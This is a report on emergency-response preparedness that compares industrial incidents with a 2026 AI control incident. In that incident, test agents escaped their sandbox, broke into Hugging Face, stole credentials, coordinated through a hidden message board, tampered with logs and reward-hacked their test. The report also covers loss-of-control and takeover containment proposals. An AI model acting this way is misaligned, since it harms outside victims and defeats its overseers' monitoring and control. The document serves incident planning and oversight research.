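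Greater Manchester Police relied on a single inspector, the Force Duty Officer, to take command at the start of a major incident. In May 2016, the Winchester Accord exercise simulated a terrorist attack at a shopping centre, and the duty officer was overwhelmed, especially in the early stages. About six months before the Manchester Arena attack, the police inspectorate warned an assistant chief constable that the force relied too heavily on this officer (Ng, 2021, *Manchester Arena bombing inquiry*).

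At 10:31 pm on 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people as a concert ended at the Manchester Arena. According to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*, the public inquiry found that by 10:57 the duty officer, Inspector Dale Sexton, was struggling to fill all his roles and was hard to reach by phone. He did not tell the other emergency services that he had activated the plan for a roaming armed terrorist.

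Sexton disputed part of this. He told the inquiry that he had not been overwhelmed and had deliberately withheld the information because he feared the other services would not send key responders into the room where the bomb had exploded. The chairman, Sir John Saunders, still concluded that he "simply had too much to do". If Sexton's explanation is right, a second officer could have answered the telephone but might not have changed his decision to withhold the information.

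The first firefighters reached the arena at 12:37 am, two hours and six minutes after the explosion. IQ Magazine's *Manchester attack report slams emergency response* also reports that only one paramedic entered the scene in the first 40 minutes. The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022) found that one of the 22 victims would probably have survived with a better emergency response. The police officer's workload was only one cause of the fire service's delay, and the service's chief later called its response "wholly inadequate and totally ineffective" (Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service, *Statement from Chief Fire Officer Dave Russel on the Manchester Arena Inquiry*).

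The inquiry found that Greater Manchester Police had known by 2017 that its duty officer could be overburdened, but had not taken adequate steps to address this. The force admitted that it had not acted on what it learned from earlier exercises. It reportedly held more than 100 relevant exercises in the two years before the attack, but it seems that no one had a deadline to reduce the duty officer's workload, and that no later exercise checked whether the change had worked.

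Some corrections came quickly after the attack. According to a timeline from Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service, its control room had new instructions before the end of May to send a commander to the scene automatically. The three emergency services also set up a shared radio channel, which their control rooms test three times a day. A dedicated telephone line to the police duty officer followed in June, and the services held a joint no-notice exercise in November.

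The services could have made changes like the dedicated line and the radio channel after Winchester Accord. The joint exercise mattered because a dedicated line still needs someone free to answer it. Police Professional's *Counter terror head ‘determined’ inquiry findings help shape response to terrorism* reports that the inquiry also recommended that people who have worked as duty officer help review the force's plans. They would know which of the listed tasks one person cannot do at the same time.

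### A four-month clock for nuclear plants

Under 10 CFR 50.54(s) (eCFR), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a nuclear plant if it concludes, partly from FEMA's findings, that emergency preparedness around the plant no longer gives "reasonable assurance" that responders can and will protect the public. Nobody had a similar power to close the Manchester Arena on the grounds that a police inspector had too many tasks.

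That conclusion starts a four-month period for correcting the faults, during which the plant may operate. If the faults remain at the end of it, the commission decides whether to shut the reactor until they are corrected or to take other enforcement action. The operator can argue that the faults are not significant for that plant, that it has adequate interim measures, or that there are other compelling reasons to keep running.

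The best-known use of the rule was at Indian Point, a plant with two working reactors about 35 miles north of midtown Manhattan. The period allowed for corrections began in August 1982. Rockland County had withdrawn from the joint emergency plan, and it was unclear whether bus drivers in Westchester County would turn up for an evacuation. In May 1983, the commission threatened to close the plant on 9 June unless the faults were corrected. New York State then offered its own staff to stand in for Rockland's, and the commission voted three to two to let the reactors keep running.

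The commission does not appear to have closed any reactor under this rule. The threat of closure did lead to a compensatory measure at Indian Point, though it took about ten months. It also put pressure on the plant's operators for something a county had declined to do.

### Who should pay for an outside responder's lapse

If a contractor falls short, the contract should let the site withhold the fee, demand a retest at the contractor's expense, and hire somebody else if the contractor fails again. Failures by public responders are harder to correct, because a town's fire service has other duties and usually owes the site no particular standard of response.

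The fairest split is probably for the town to pay for the fire service it would need anyway, and for the site to pay for what its hazard adds, such as chemical suits and training to use them. The site makes money from the hazard, and taxpayers who gain nothing from it should not have to subsidise its safety. FEMA already partly follows this principle by charging nuclear operators fees to cover its preparedness programme around their plants.

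This arrangement has drawbacks. A fire chief whose new truck came from the chemical works may hesitate to report that the works is badly run. The money can also stop if the company closes, even though its tanks remain. If a small depot can't afford its share, several sites could pay into a common fund according to the quantities they store. If companies paid through the town or county, the fire chief wouldn't have to ask them for money.

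Some outside bodies will refuse to take part whatever they are offered. In 1983, Suffolk County on Long Island decided that the area around the new Shoreham nuclear plant could not be evacuated safely, and it refused to join in emergency planning. The utility built a response organisation from its own employees, and the plant received a full operating licence in 1989, but by then the company had agreed with the state to close it. Shoreham had cost more than $5 billion and never entered commercial service.

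A county that honestly believes an evacuation would fail should not sign a plan that promises one, though the plant's supporters saw such a refusal as a local veto over a federal decision. A company can avoid the worst of this conflict by getting and testing the outside body's commitment before it builds.

A dispute over the cost of training should not delay the compensatory measure. The fire service may need a year to find the money, but the site can immediately reduce the amount of gas in its pipe.

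### When to reduce or stop operations

A site should stop the hazardous work if a failed response could let people die, no compensatory measure would act within the hazard window, and nobody can give a credible date for the correction. This decision is easiest before the work starts. At Cabin Creek, the companies could have postponed the job until they had a qualified rescue team in place.

Stopping a plant that is already running can be less helpful. A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, and a tank of toxic liquid is dangerous whether or not the plant is using it. Starting and stopping a chemical process also carries risks. Reducing the amount of hazardous material on site, or avoiding the riskiest tasks at night, often protects people better than shutting the plant down.

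Operators object that such limits can cost far more than the risk justifies, and they are sometimes right. Suppose the pipe at the chemical works has a serious leak once in 100 years, equally likely at any hour. The chance of a leak outside normal working hours in any one week is then about 1 in 6,800. If smaller, more frequent deliveries cost $2,000 a week, they are worth the money if a leak would otherwise do about $14 million of harm, which is roughly the value US transport officials place on preventing one death. Closing the whole works at a cost of $500,000 a week would make sense only if a leak would do about $3.4 billion of harm.

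The objection is therefore much stronger against a shutdown than against a cheap limit on the inventory. It also depends on an estimated leak rate, which usually comes from the operator. Alyeska estimated that a very large spill would happen once in 241 years, and one happened three years later. If the real leak rate at the works were ten times the estimate, a tenth of the harm would be enough to justify each measure.

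The operator saves the $2,000, but the people in the nearest houses bear the risk of breathing the gas. British safety law tilts the comparison towards safety by letting an employer refuse a precaution because of its cost only if that cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. An operator who wants to keep running with a known fault should at least have to show the calculation to someone who does not share the savings.

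## Who responds to AI incidents, and how quickly help came in 2026

An AI developer can also face an emergency that it can't handle alone. In an *AI control incident*, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by taking actions on computers) takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's limits. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it before OpenAI's staff realised that their agents were responsible.

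### Whom a developer can call

| Outside party | What it can do | What it needs | What secures its help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim | Notice the incident, protect its own systems, supply evidence | A contact at the developer who can stop the agents | Only its own interest |
| Cloud or network provider | Cut off machines, accounts or traffic | To know exactly what to cut off | A service contract, which may not cover emergencies |
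| Supplier of the software involved | Reproduce a fault and repair it | Technical details of the fault | A support contract, and its duty to other customers |
| Security firm | Trace an intrusion and help to remove it | Logs and access to the affected systems | A paid retainer |
| Independent evaluator | Work out what the agents did and why | Transcripts, interviews and use of the models | The developer's invitation |
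| CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency | Advise, warn other organisations, help on request | A request and technical evidence | Voluntary arrangements |
| CAISI, the AI centre at the US standards agency NIST | Test models and write guidance | Access to models | Voluntary agreements |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test models and study their behaviour | Access to models | Voluntary agreements |

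Only the security firm is normally under contract to respond quickly, and it may have promised the same few specialists to several customers, like the spill contractor that serves six plants on one river.

The victim of an AI incident can do a lot without anyone's permission. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that the company fixed the vulnerabilities the attacker used, rebuilt the affected machines, changed its credentials, called in outside forensic specialists and told law enforcement. But the company did not know which AI model was behind the attack, so it could not ask anyone to switch the agents off.

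Cloud providers could do that in some cases. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, suggest that companies renting out computing power could watch for AI systems copying themselves without permission and cut off the hardware those systems need. This works only if the provider can tell a runaway system from an ordinary customer, and it doesn't help when the developer owns the machines. A provider can also help on a smaller scale. In July the agents stored material in an account at a company that OpenAI calls "Organization 1" and ran commands on a machine that a customer rented from Modal, a cloud company. Either firm could have closed its part of the route if someone had told it which account or machine to check.

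Independent evaluators mostly help later, by explaining what happened. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had three people working at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks thorough investigators need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Few companies would give a stranger that much access on the first day of an emergency, so investigators would have to negotiate it beforehand.

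None of the government bodies in the table is a fire service for AI. CISA comes closest, because it already helps organisations that hackers have attacked. Its January 2025 AI playbook explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI-related cyber incidents with CISA and each other. It does not create a crew that would go to a developer and stop an agent.

NIST has begun to work on the gap. The White House's AI Action Plan told it to help bring AI into the standards, practices and technical equipment of incident response teams, including "fly-away kits", the gear a team takes to a site. In *AI Incident Management*, slides for a May workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed splitting the work into attacks on AI systems, such as the theft of a model, and harm from misuse or malfunction. They also asked whether existing guidance was sufficient, so two months before the July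 incident the federal government was still deciding what kind of help to plan for.

The July incident fits both parts. Raunak and Cihon list "reward hacking", in which a system earns a good score in a way its designers did not intend, as a malfunction, and OpenAI blames reward hacking for the agents' behaviour. But the agents also broke into computers and stole credentials, which is work for a cybersecurity team. NIST's two sets of guidance will need to begin with the same steps, so that responders can start before anyone has established the cause.

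### What happened, and who noticed

OpenAI ran its tests in a closed environment that was supposed to keep the agents off the open internet. Agents got round those limits several times in May, June and July. The table covers three episodes, using dates from OpenAI's 26 August technical report and Hugging Face's account.

| | An internal server at OpenAI | Hugging Face | OpenAI's wider systems |
|---|---|---|---|
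| What happened | Agents gained administrator control of a server that supplies software | Agents broke in and copied data and source code | Agents took control of machines and read stored keys |
| When | 26 June to 5 July | 11 to 13 July | 19 July |
| First notice | 27 June | Between 13 and 16 July | 19 July |
| Who noticed | OpenAI's monitoring | Hugging Face | OpenAI's monitoring |
| Containment | OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, but agents were on the internet again by 8 July | Hugging Face removed the intruder by 16 July, and OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July | OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July |
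| Notice to others | The software's maker, on 6 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | The public, by 7 August |
| Outside review | Before the period set for METR's review | METR and Redwood Research, published on 26 August | After the period set for METR's review |

The response time can be compared with the hazard window, as at a chemical works. Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server at 12:06 am on 8 July (all times are in UTC). They obtained their first confidential data from Hugging Face at 4:38 am on 11 July and were copying its source code by 12:50 am on 13 July. OpenAI therefore had about 76 hours to stop the agents before the break-in, and about another 44 hours to stop them before they copied the source code. Its responders began to stop the test runs at 5:37 pm on 19 July, nearly 12 days after the agents reached the internet.

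Almost all of that delay was the time it took to detect the incident. A faster call or a larger security firm on retainer would have made no difference in those 12 days, because nobody at OpenAI knew there was an incident.

The rest of the response was also too slow to keep up with the agents. An alert about unusual account activity came at 12:03 pm on 19 July. By 2:43 pm agents had begun reading stored passwords and keys, 956 in all, and by 4 pm they had full control of a machine outside their test. They solved the test's puzzle at 5:34 pm. Responders began stopping the runs at 5:37 pm, five and a half hours after the alert. But the alert did not name a test or mention Hugging Face, and staff had to work out where the activity was coming from.

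Hugging Face may have lost time too. The intrusion ran over a weekend, and the company has since improved its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It doesn't give the hour it first noticed the intruder, so outsiders can't tell how much sooner the improved alerts would have caught the intrusion.

It is also hard to say when OpenAI finished containing the incident. It blocked the test completely on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work using that family of research models. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had done most of the damage. Staff then found another version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. A plan for "containment within a day" could count as a success or a failure, depending on which date the company chose.

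### The earlier warnings

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another on the server and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The responders traced it to a hacking test and saw agents using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

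The server crashed late on 4 July under the agents' heavy use. The next day staff found that an intruder had administrator control and took the server offline. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at that time that the message board existed or understand why it mattered. Some of their own responders had known about it for eight days. Outside help would not have fixed this communication failure, because the people who knew about the board and the people who could stop the tests worked for the same company.

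OpenAI then corrected the fault it had found by rebuilding the server, removing a shared password from new work and blocking the known weaknesses. It restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. The first three recorded attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt server failed. Three failures would be weak evidence that the fix worked even if the attempts were all alike, and the agents went on to try other methods. They reached the internet again within about a day of the restart.

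OpenAI had looked well prepared on paper. It told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares developers' safety practices, that it had formal response plans, thresholds for escalation and staff on call. It could also withdraw a released model worldwide, and had done so in 2025 with a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. That ability was of little use in July, when the main cause was a research model that OpenAI had never released.

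OpenAI had no rule for what staff should do when agents misbehave during a test. It is now writing one that sets the severity levels that trigger a response, lists the teams that must take part, and states who may pause or end the work. This capability seems never to have existed, and the formal plans may have made its absence harder to see.

### How two companies found that they had the same incident

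On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left in the account at Organization 1. They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials cancelled and learned that it had already replaced two of them while responding to an attack on its own systems. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. Together, these findings showed that the companies were very likely investigating the same incident.

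Each company had part of the answer and no obvious reason to share it with the other. If Hugging Face had already found the server's name by 17 July, the two security teams could have settled the matter by talking directly that day, two days before OpenAI's alert. The published accounts don't give the date Hugging Face found it. Even so, a developer could easily publish a phone number that outside security teams can call at any hour to ask "Is this yours?", and give whoever answers the authority to stop a test.

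The outside review began quickly for an accident investigation. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it started a week before OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, which means no later than the end of July. The findings came out on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack. METR states that OpenAI withheld nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report says so.

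Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, notes, however, that OpenAI limited the review to 7 to 13 July, when about 1,200 agents were using the message board. The review therefore did not cover the alert of 27 June or the slow response on the afternoon of 19 July. The investigators were studying the agents' behaviour, so OpenAI remains the main source on why its staff did not step in sooner. Its report is frank about several failures, but a fire service that failed a customer would not normally be the only one to report on why.

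One incident at one developer isn't enough to establish how quickly help usually comes. In this case, Hugging Face protected itself, OpenAI's own staff stopped the agents, and the outsiders that OpenAI brought in checked findings and explained the agents' behaviour afterwards.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates the three tasks in its title, which people often discuss as if they were one. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

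| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | All the time | After an incident, within a set period | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Who is involved | Companies, researchers and governments | A company tells an authority | The developer's teams and those affected, with outside help |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containing the incident and repairing the damage |

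The distinction is useful because each task can succeed while the others fail. On 6 July, OpenAI told JFrog, the maker of the server software, about a weakness. That was good information sharing, but it did not help Hugging Face five days later. A company could also send a flawless report to a regulator while its agents were still running.

Members of the Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. They may use this information to improve their response plans, among other things. Hugging Face was not one of the six companies in the scheme. The next victim could just as easily be a hospital or a bank, which would not receive the information either. The Forum hopes to bring in other leading AI developers and to explore sharing with governments.

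The Forum also argues that laws should require companies to report only clearly defined, serious incidents, and leave near misses and early signs to voluntary sharing. Too many trivial reports could make the important ones harder to notice, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in keeping the requirements narrow. The alert of 27 June was the kind of early sign that the Forum would leave to voluntary sharing. A stricter law might not have helped, since the staff who saw the alert did not think it serious enough to stop a test, let alone to tell anyone outside.

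### Reporting deadlines in December 2026

| Law or code | Status in December 2026 | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and 15 days for other critical safety incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, but not in force until 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
| The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but a recognised way to comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and up to 15 for other harm |

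According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the European code also requires a developer to send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The code directs developers to monitor the news and incident databases for trouble involving their models, and to give outsiders a clear way to report it. Hugging Face could have reported the incident through such a channel if it had known which developer to contact.

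These deadlines run from when the developer discovers the incident or learns that its model was involved, so, like a fire service's log, they don't count the time before that. If the European five-day limit had applied to the July incident, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report it, 12 days after its agents copied the source code. It is unclear whether the limit applied, because the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype. California's 24-hour rule probably didn't apply, because stolen code and credentials don't usually put anyone in imminent danger of death.

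California's 24-hour rule, which Zhang and colleagues say allows the state to mount a rapid emergency response, does so only if the state has responders to send. Under the law, companies report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates mutual aid between the state's fire departments and can call on hundreds of engines for a wildfire. The law doesn't give the office a team that could respond to a runaway AI agent. The Frontier Model Forum warns against treating a duty to report as if it supplied the capacity to respond.

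Reporting an incident can still warn other companies that run the same software, and it leaves a record that the developer can't quietly revise. A regulator that receives several similar reports may also see a pattern that no single company could. These benefits don't help the reporting company during the incident itself.

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute looked for published plans on reporting serious incidents and found none at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, though the companies may have had internal ones. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave the fullest survey answer on emergency response. It said it had a written plan with a named commander, staff on duty at all hours, and agreed contacts at government agencies whom it could reach within 24 hours. These claims were self-reported, so an inspector would still want to test them by calling the contacts in the middle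 of the night.

### Proposals for a loss of control

Several researchers have planned for incidents much worse than the one in July. The 2026 International AI Safety Report defines *loss of control* as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The July incident falls well short of that definition because OpenAI regained control by ending its tests. The response tasks are similar in both cases, however, because someone has to notice the problem, decide what to do and cut the system off.

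Two RAND papers from 2025 treat this as a problem of emergency planning. Somani and colleagues describe how organisations could detect a loss of control, escalate it to the right people and contain it, and stress coordination between developers, governments and others. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that governments should start planning now, and outline the institutions they would need first. In a third paper, Vermeer examines last resorts for a system that has already spread around the world, including an internet shutdown and an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion. The pulse would destroy electronics over a wide area, and either measure would also keep most responders from helping.

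*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives the most detailed scheme of measures. It divides incidents in which humans could still regain control into two kinds. In an accidental incident, nobody and nothing is working against the responders. For example, many AI systems might interact faster than people can supervise them. The paper recommends *circuit-breakers* for these incidents, which are automatic cut-offs installed in advance that people can reset quickly, like trading halts on a stock exchange. In an adversarial incident, an AI system resists control, and responders need a series of escalating steps that officials have authorised beforehand.

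The steps range from closer monitoring and isolating one system, through shutting down networks and data centres, to cutting off electricity. Gruetzemacher accepts that cutting off electricity could itself be catastrophic. He therefore wants countries to secure food, medicine and backup power, partly so that officials would dare to give the order.

His other main point is that responders must remove the threat before they relax containment, or they will be back where they started. OpenAI's experience in July strongly supports this. It isolated the server on 5 July and restarted the tests two days later. On 8 July, agents that had been in training while the first message board existed set up another. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator control. Rebuilding the server had removed neither what the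 models had learned nor all of what the agents had left behind.

The July incident also had features of both his kinds, accidental and adversarial. It sounds accidental because OpenAI found no plan to escape human control for its own sake, and the agents were trying to score well on a test. But when staff blocked one route, the agents found another, as an adversary would. Resetting a circuit-breaker quickly would therefore have been a mistake, and the circuit-breaker itself may have been the wrong tool.

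Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his scheme. He argues that a response should still work when they are poor, and that catastrophes may be easier to spot than lesser incidents. The first claim is hard to accept after a case in which detection took nearly 12 days. Circuit-breakers would solve part of the problem, because with an automatic cut-off nobody would have asked the on-call staff on 27 June whether the test really needed to stop. They would also cause false alarms. Suppose that each unnecessary stop costs $10,000 in lost computing time, and that only one stop in a hundred is justified. The false alarms would then cost about $1 million for every real incident caught. That may be worth the money to a developer that had to halt the training of its most advanced research model in July.

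The most practical idea for outside help is a single sentence in the paper by Zhang and colleagues, which suggests that a company in an emergency might call on experts it had already vetted, from government or independent organisations, to advise it or help repair its models. They do not work out how the experts would be chosen, paid or called. They are mainly interested in prevention, and compare their approach to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes. China already has a general structure for responding to AI emergencies. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious disease, and official guidelines for AI services divide the work into preparation, warning, response and recovery.

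Those details would determine whether the experts could help. Vetting would have to cover confidentiality, conflicts of interest and security checks, and each expert would need a working account before the emergency. Someone would also have to find out how many other developers had listed the same experts. A testable version of the promise would be "Two named outsiders can read the agents' transcripts within four hours of a call, on any day", which would probably be false at most companies today.

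### Where the comparison with a fire service fails

People had time to respond to the July incident, despite the usual objection that AI moves too fast for plans that rely on them. Greenblatt reports that the agents found a way to cheat on any task in the test within four hours, and posted the first stolen Hugging Face credentials to their message board 26 minutes after obtaining confidential data. But they took more than three days to get from the internet into Hugging Face, and nearly two more to reach its source code. Even volunteer responders could have acted in that time. People used it up by being slow to notice and decide, so the agents' speed doesn't excuse the July response. In the next incident, faster agents may not leave people enough time to make a telephone call, and then only an automatic cut-off or a limit set beforehand would help.

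Secrecy is a larger difference today. Anyone can see smoke, but an AI control incident can be invisible from outside the company until it reaches a victim. A fire crew can enter a burning building without negotiating a contract, whereas an AI developer decides who may come in, what they may see and which days they may study. The developer has good reason to be cautious, because a stranger with access to its models could steal them or leak customers' data. OpenAI retained the security firm CrowdStrike and other experts to assist its outside lawyers, an arrangement companies often use to keep findings confidential if someone sues.

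The evidence may also be less reliable than at a fire, which can destroy records but doesn't falsify them. Greenblatt and his colleagues found that agents had tried to tamper with logs, so an investigator of an AI incident has to consider whether the remaining records were altered to mislead.

Mutual aid depends on the neighbours not being hit by the same emergency. When West's depot burned, the next town's engines still worked. AI developers and their customers often run the same software, and thousands of companies may use copies of the same model, so a fault in either can appear in many places at once. The weaknesses that the agents found in July were in a commercial product with other users, which is why OpenAI reported them to JFrog. If someone had exploited them widely, every affected company would have wanted the same few specialists, and other companies would have had none to spare.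 A regulator could at least count how many companies name each security firm in their plans.

Finally, responders may depend on tools that they can't use during the incident. Hugging Face wanted to use leading commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the material looked like an attack. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers. The analysis took hours rather than the usual days. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it. The company has an interest in recommending this because its business is hosting downloadable models, but the advice is sound. The response team at Festus had a similar problem because its breathing apparatus was stored beside the leak.

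The problem was worse at OpenAI, where the keys that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the company's security monitoring. Responders in that position can't be sure that their alarms still work or that nobody is reading their messages. A developer needs a second way to see what its agents are doing, a way to reach outside help without using the same network, and a switch that a person can reach by hand.

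## Testing the incident response of an AI developer

A developer can install a hand-operated switch and a separate line to outside help and still not know whether anyone would use them at 2 am on a Sunday. It can find out the way a chemical plant would, by making the call and timing what happens. American agencies have recommended drills for AI developers since October 2026 but have left the details to the companies.

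### What the October 2026 practices ask for

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

Under the agencies' definition, an event is a control incident only if nobody instructed the agent to do what it did. This excludes cases where the agent follows instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, though the victim may not be able to tell that the agent was following instructions. The agencies also define a near miss, an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so.

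OpenAI's alert of 27 June would have counted as at least a near miss. The agencies want developers to write down warning signs and severity scores in advance. With such a list, the on-call staff would not have had to rely on their judgement alone when they advised against stopping the test.

The table groups the ten practices by stage. The tests in the last column are suggestions and do not come from the agencies.

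| Stage | Practices | A test that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | Describe an incident to several on-call staff and see whether they give it the same severity |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and protecting the monitors | Cross a forbidden boundary on purpose and time the alarm |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence; 6. Stopping unwanted activity | Time a halt, then ask someone to reconstruct events from the logs |
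| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before agents resume | Replay the incident against the new controls |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with those affected; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public | Ask a mock victim whether the information was enough to act on |

In a single sentence, the agencies say that developers should run drills and simulations that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. They give no frequency, time limit or pass mark, so a company could comply by holding one tabletop exercise in which the participants agreed that they would stop the agents quickly.

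The agencies are just as brief about reports from outsiders. They say developers should create "inbound reporting channels", but don't specify that anyone must read the reports at weekends. To use these channels, a victim needs to know that an AI agent was involved, and whose it was. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga objects that the agencies wrote mainly for developers, although about half of the recent incidents reached an outside party. He mentions a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days, and a breach that OpenAI reported to Australia after 84 days. His company sells security services to potential victims, but the complaint is fair, because a hospital or a police force can use the developer's reporting line only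 if its own staff know when to call. In a self-check for vendors' customers, the training organisation SANS asks whether their plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call and what to request.

According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies recommend that independent auditors and evaluators assess a developer's protocols for control, monitoring and incident detection. A developer that wants to know how fast its people respond should also ask the auditors to time them.

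Under the shutdown practices summarized in the National Law Review, developers should automatically shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents and cancel any credentials the agents have reached. Their shutdown policies should also cover cases where a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. This is sensible because a developer needs working monitors to know whether its agents are behaving. Each company still has to decide who may order a shutdown if the automatic system doesn't start one.

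Before restarting, a developer should check that its monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. It should also confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agents did. Senior leaders should approve the restart only if they find the risk acceptable, and the developer should record the risk it has accepted and prepare an after-action report.

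A replay tests only the route that the agents took last time, and in July OpenAI's agents tried other routes when their first attempts failed. A developer should therefore also let a tester look for new routes before it restarts.

The agencies also recommend that recovery from an incident during training neither reinforce the behaviour that led to it nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect. This has no equivalent at a chemical works, because the equipment there does not learn from how an incident is handled. A developer should probably also keep the records of its drills out of its training data, since a model could learn from those too.

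The practices are voluntary, but the National Law Review summary predicts that they will become the benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. If it is right, developers will have a good reason to keep records of their drills, and a court or regulator would need to ask what those drills measured.

### What NIST's workshop found missing

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced Internal Report 8621, published on 2 November. The report summarises a May workshop with more than 400 participants from government, industry and universities. Several of their concerns affect how a developer should design a test.

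According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants warned that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can use many tools and connected services. Stopping activity on one machine should therefore not be enough to pass a halt drill. Participants also noted that an AI system may behave differently under the same conditions, so investigators can't rely on reproducing an incident later. If the logs are incomplete, investigators may never recover the missing evidence.

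Model providers, cloud companies and resellers may also hold much of that evidence or control parts of the repair. Participants wanted contracts to include audit rights, duties to notify customers of incidents and promises to supply evidence. These clauses resemble a spill contractor's retainer, and a customer can test them in the same way, by asking for the logs one evening and timing the reply.

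The trade publication MeriTalk reports that participants also feared agent failures might unfold faster than people can respond. NIST plans to revise SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response, but has set no deadlines. The revision may cover attacks and malfunctions in separate parts, as Raunak and Cihon proposed. Until then, developers can use a response framework that the Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, published in March. It has sections on dividing duties between providers and customers and on training response teams.

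Robert Saul runs the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers with incidents. In an abstract that NIST (2026) published for the workshop, he wrote that organisations are deploying AI faster than they update their response plans. In the slides from his talk, Saul (2026) suggested an inexpensive remedy. Before an incident, teams should draw up a decision tree showing what they can isolate without breaking live services and what harm doing nothing could cause. A manager who has to work this out at 3 am will probably take longer and may get it wrong.

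### What agencies and developers have practised

CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two exercises held in 2024. According to SecurityWeek, more than 50 experts from government and industry attended the first, at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. In the second, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tested a draft of the playbook that CISA published in January 2025. A participant from Cisco wrote that one of the exercises included representatives from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, the FBI and the NSA.

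The exercises gave these organisations a chance to meet and led to a playbook. CISA describes the exercises' aims and participants but gives no response times or scores, so outsiders can't tell how well anyone did. The first exercise, which OpenAI attended with federal agencies, concentrated on incidents that threatened an AI system, the systems it enables or the information stored on them. It may not have covered the situation OpenAI faced two years later, in July 2026, when the AI was the source of the attack and another company was the target.

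In its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI said that its safety advisory group would call for safety drills, with a recommended minimum of one a year, so that staff could practise responding to a fast-moving emergency. The company has since revised the framework, and it is unclear whether the recommendation still stands. OpenAI does not appear to have published the results of any drill.

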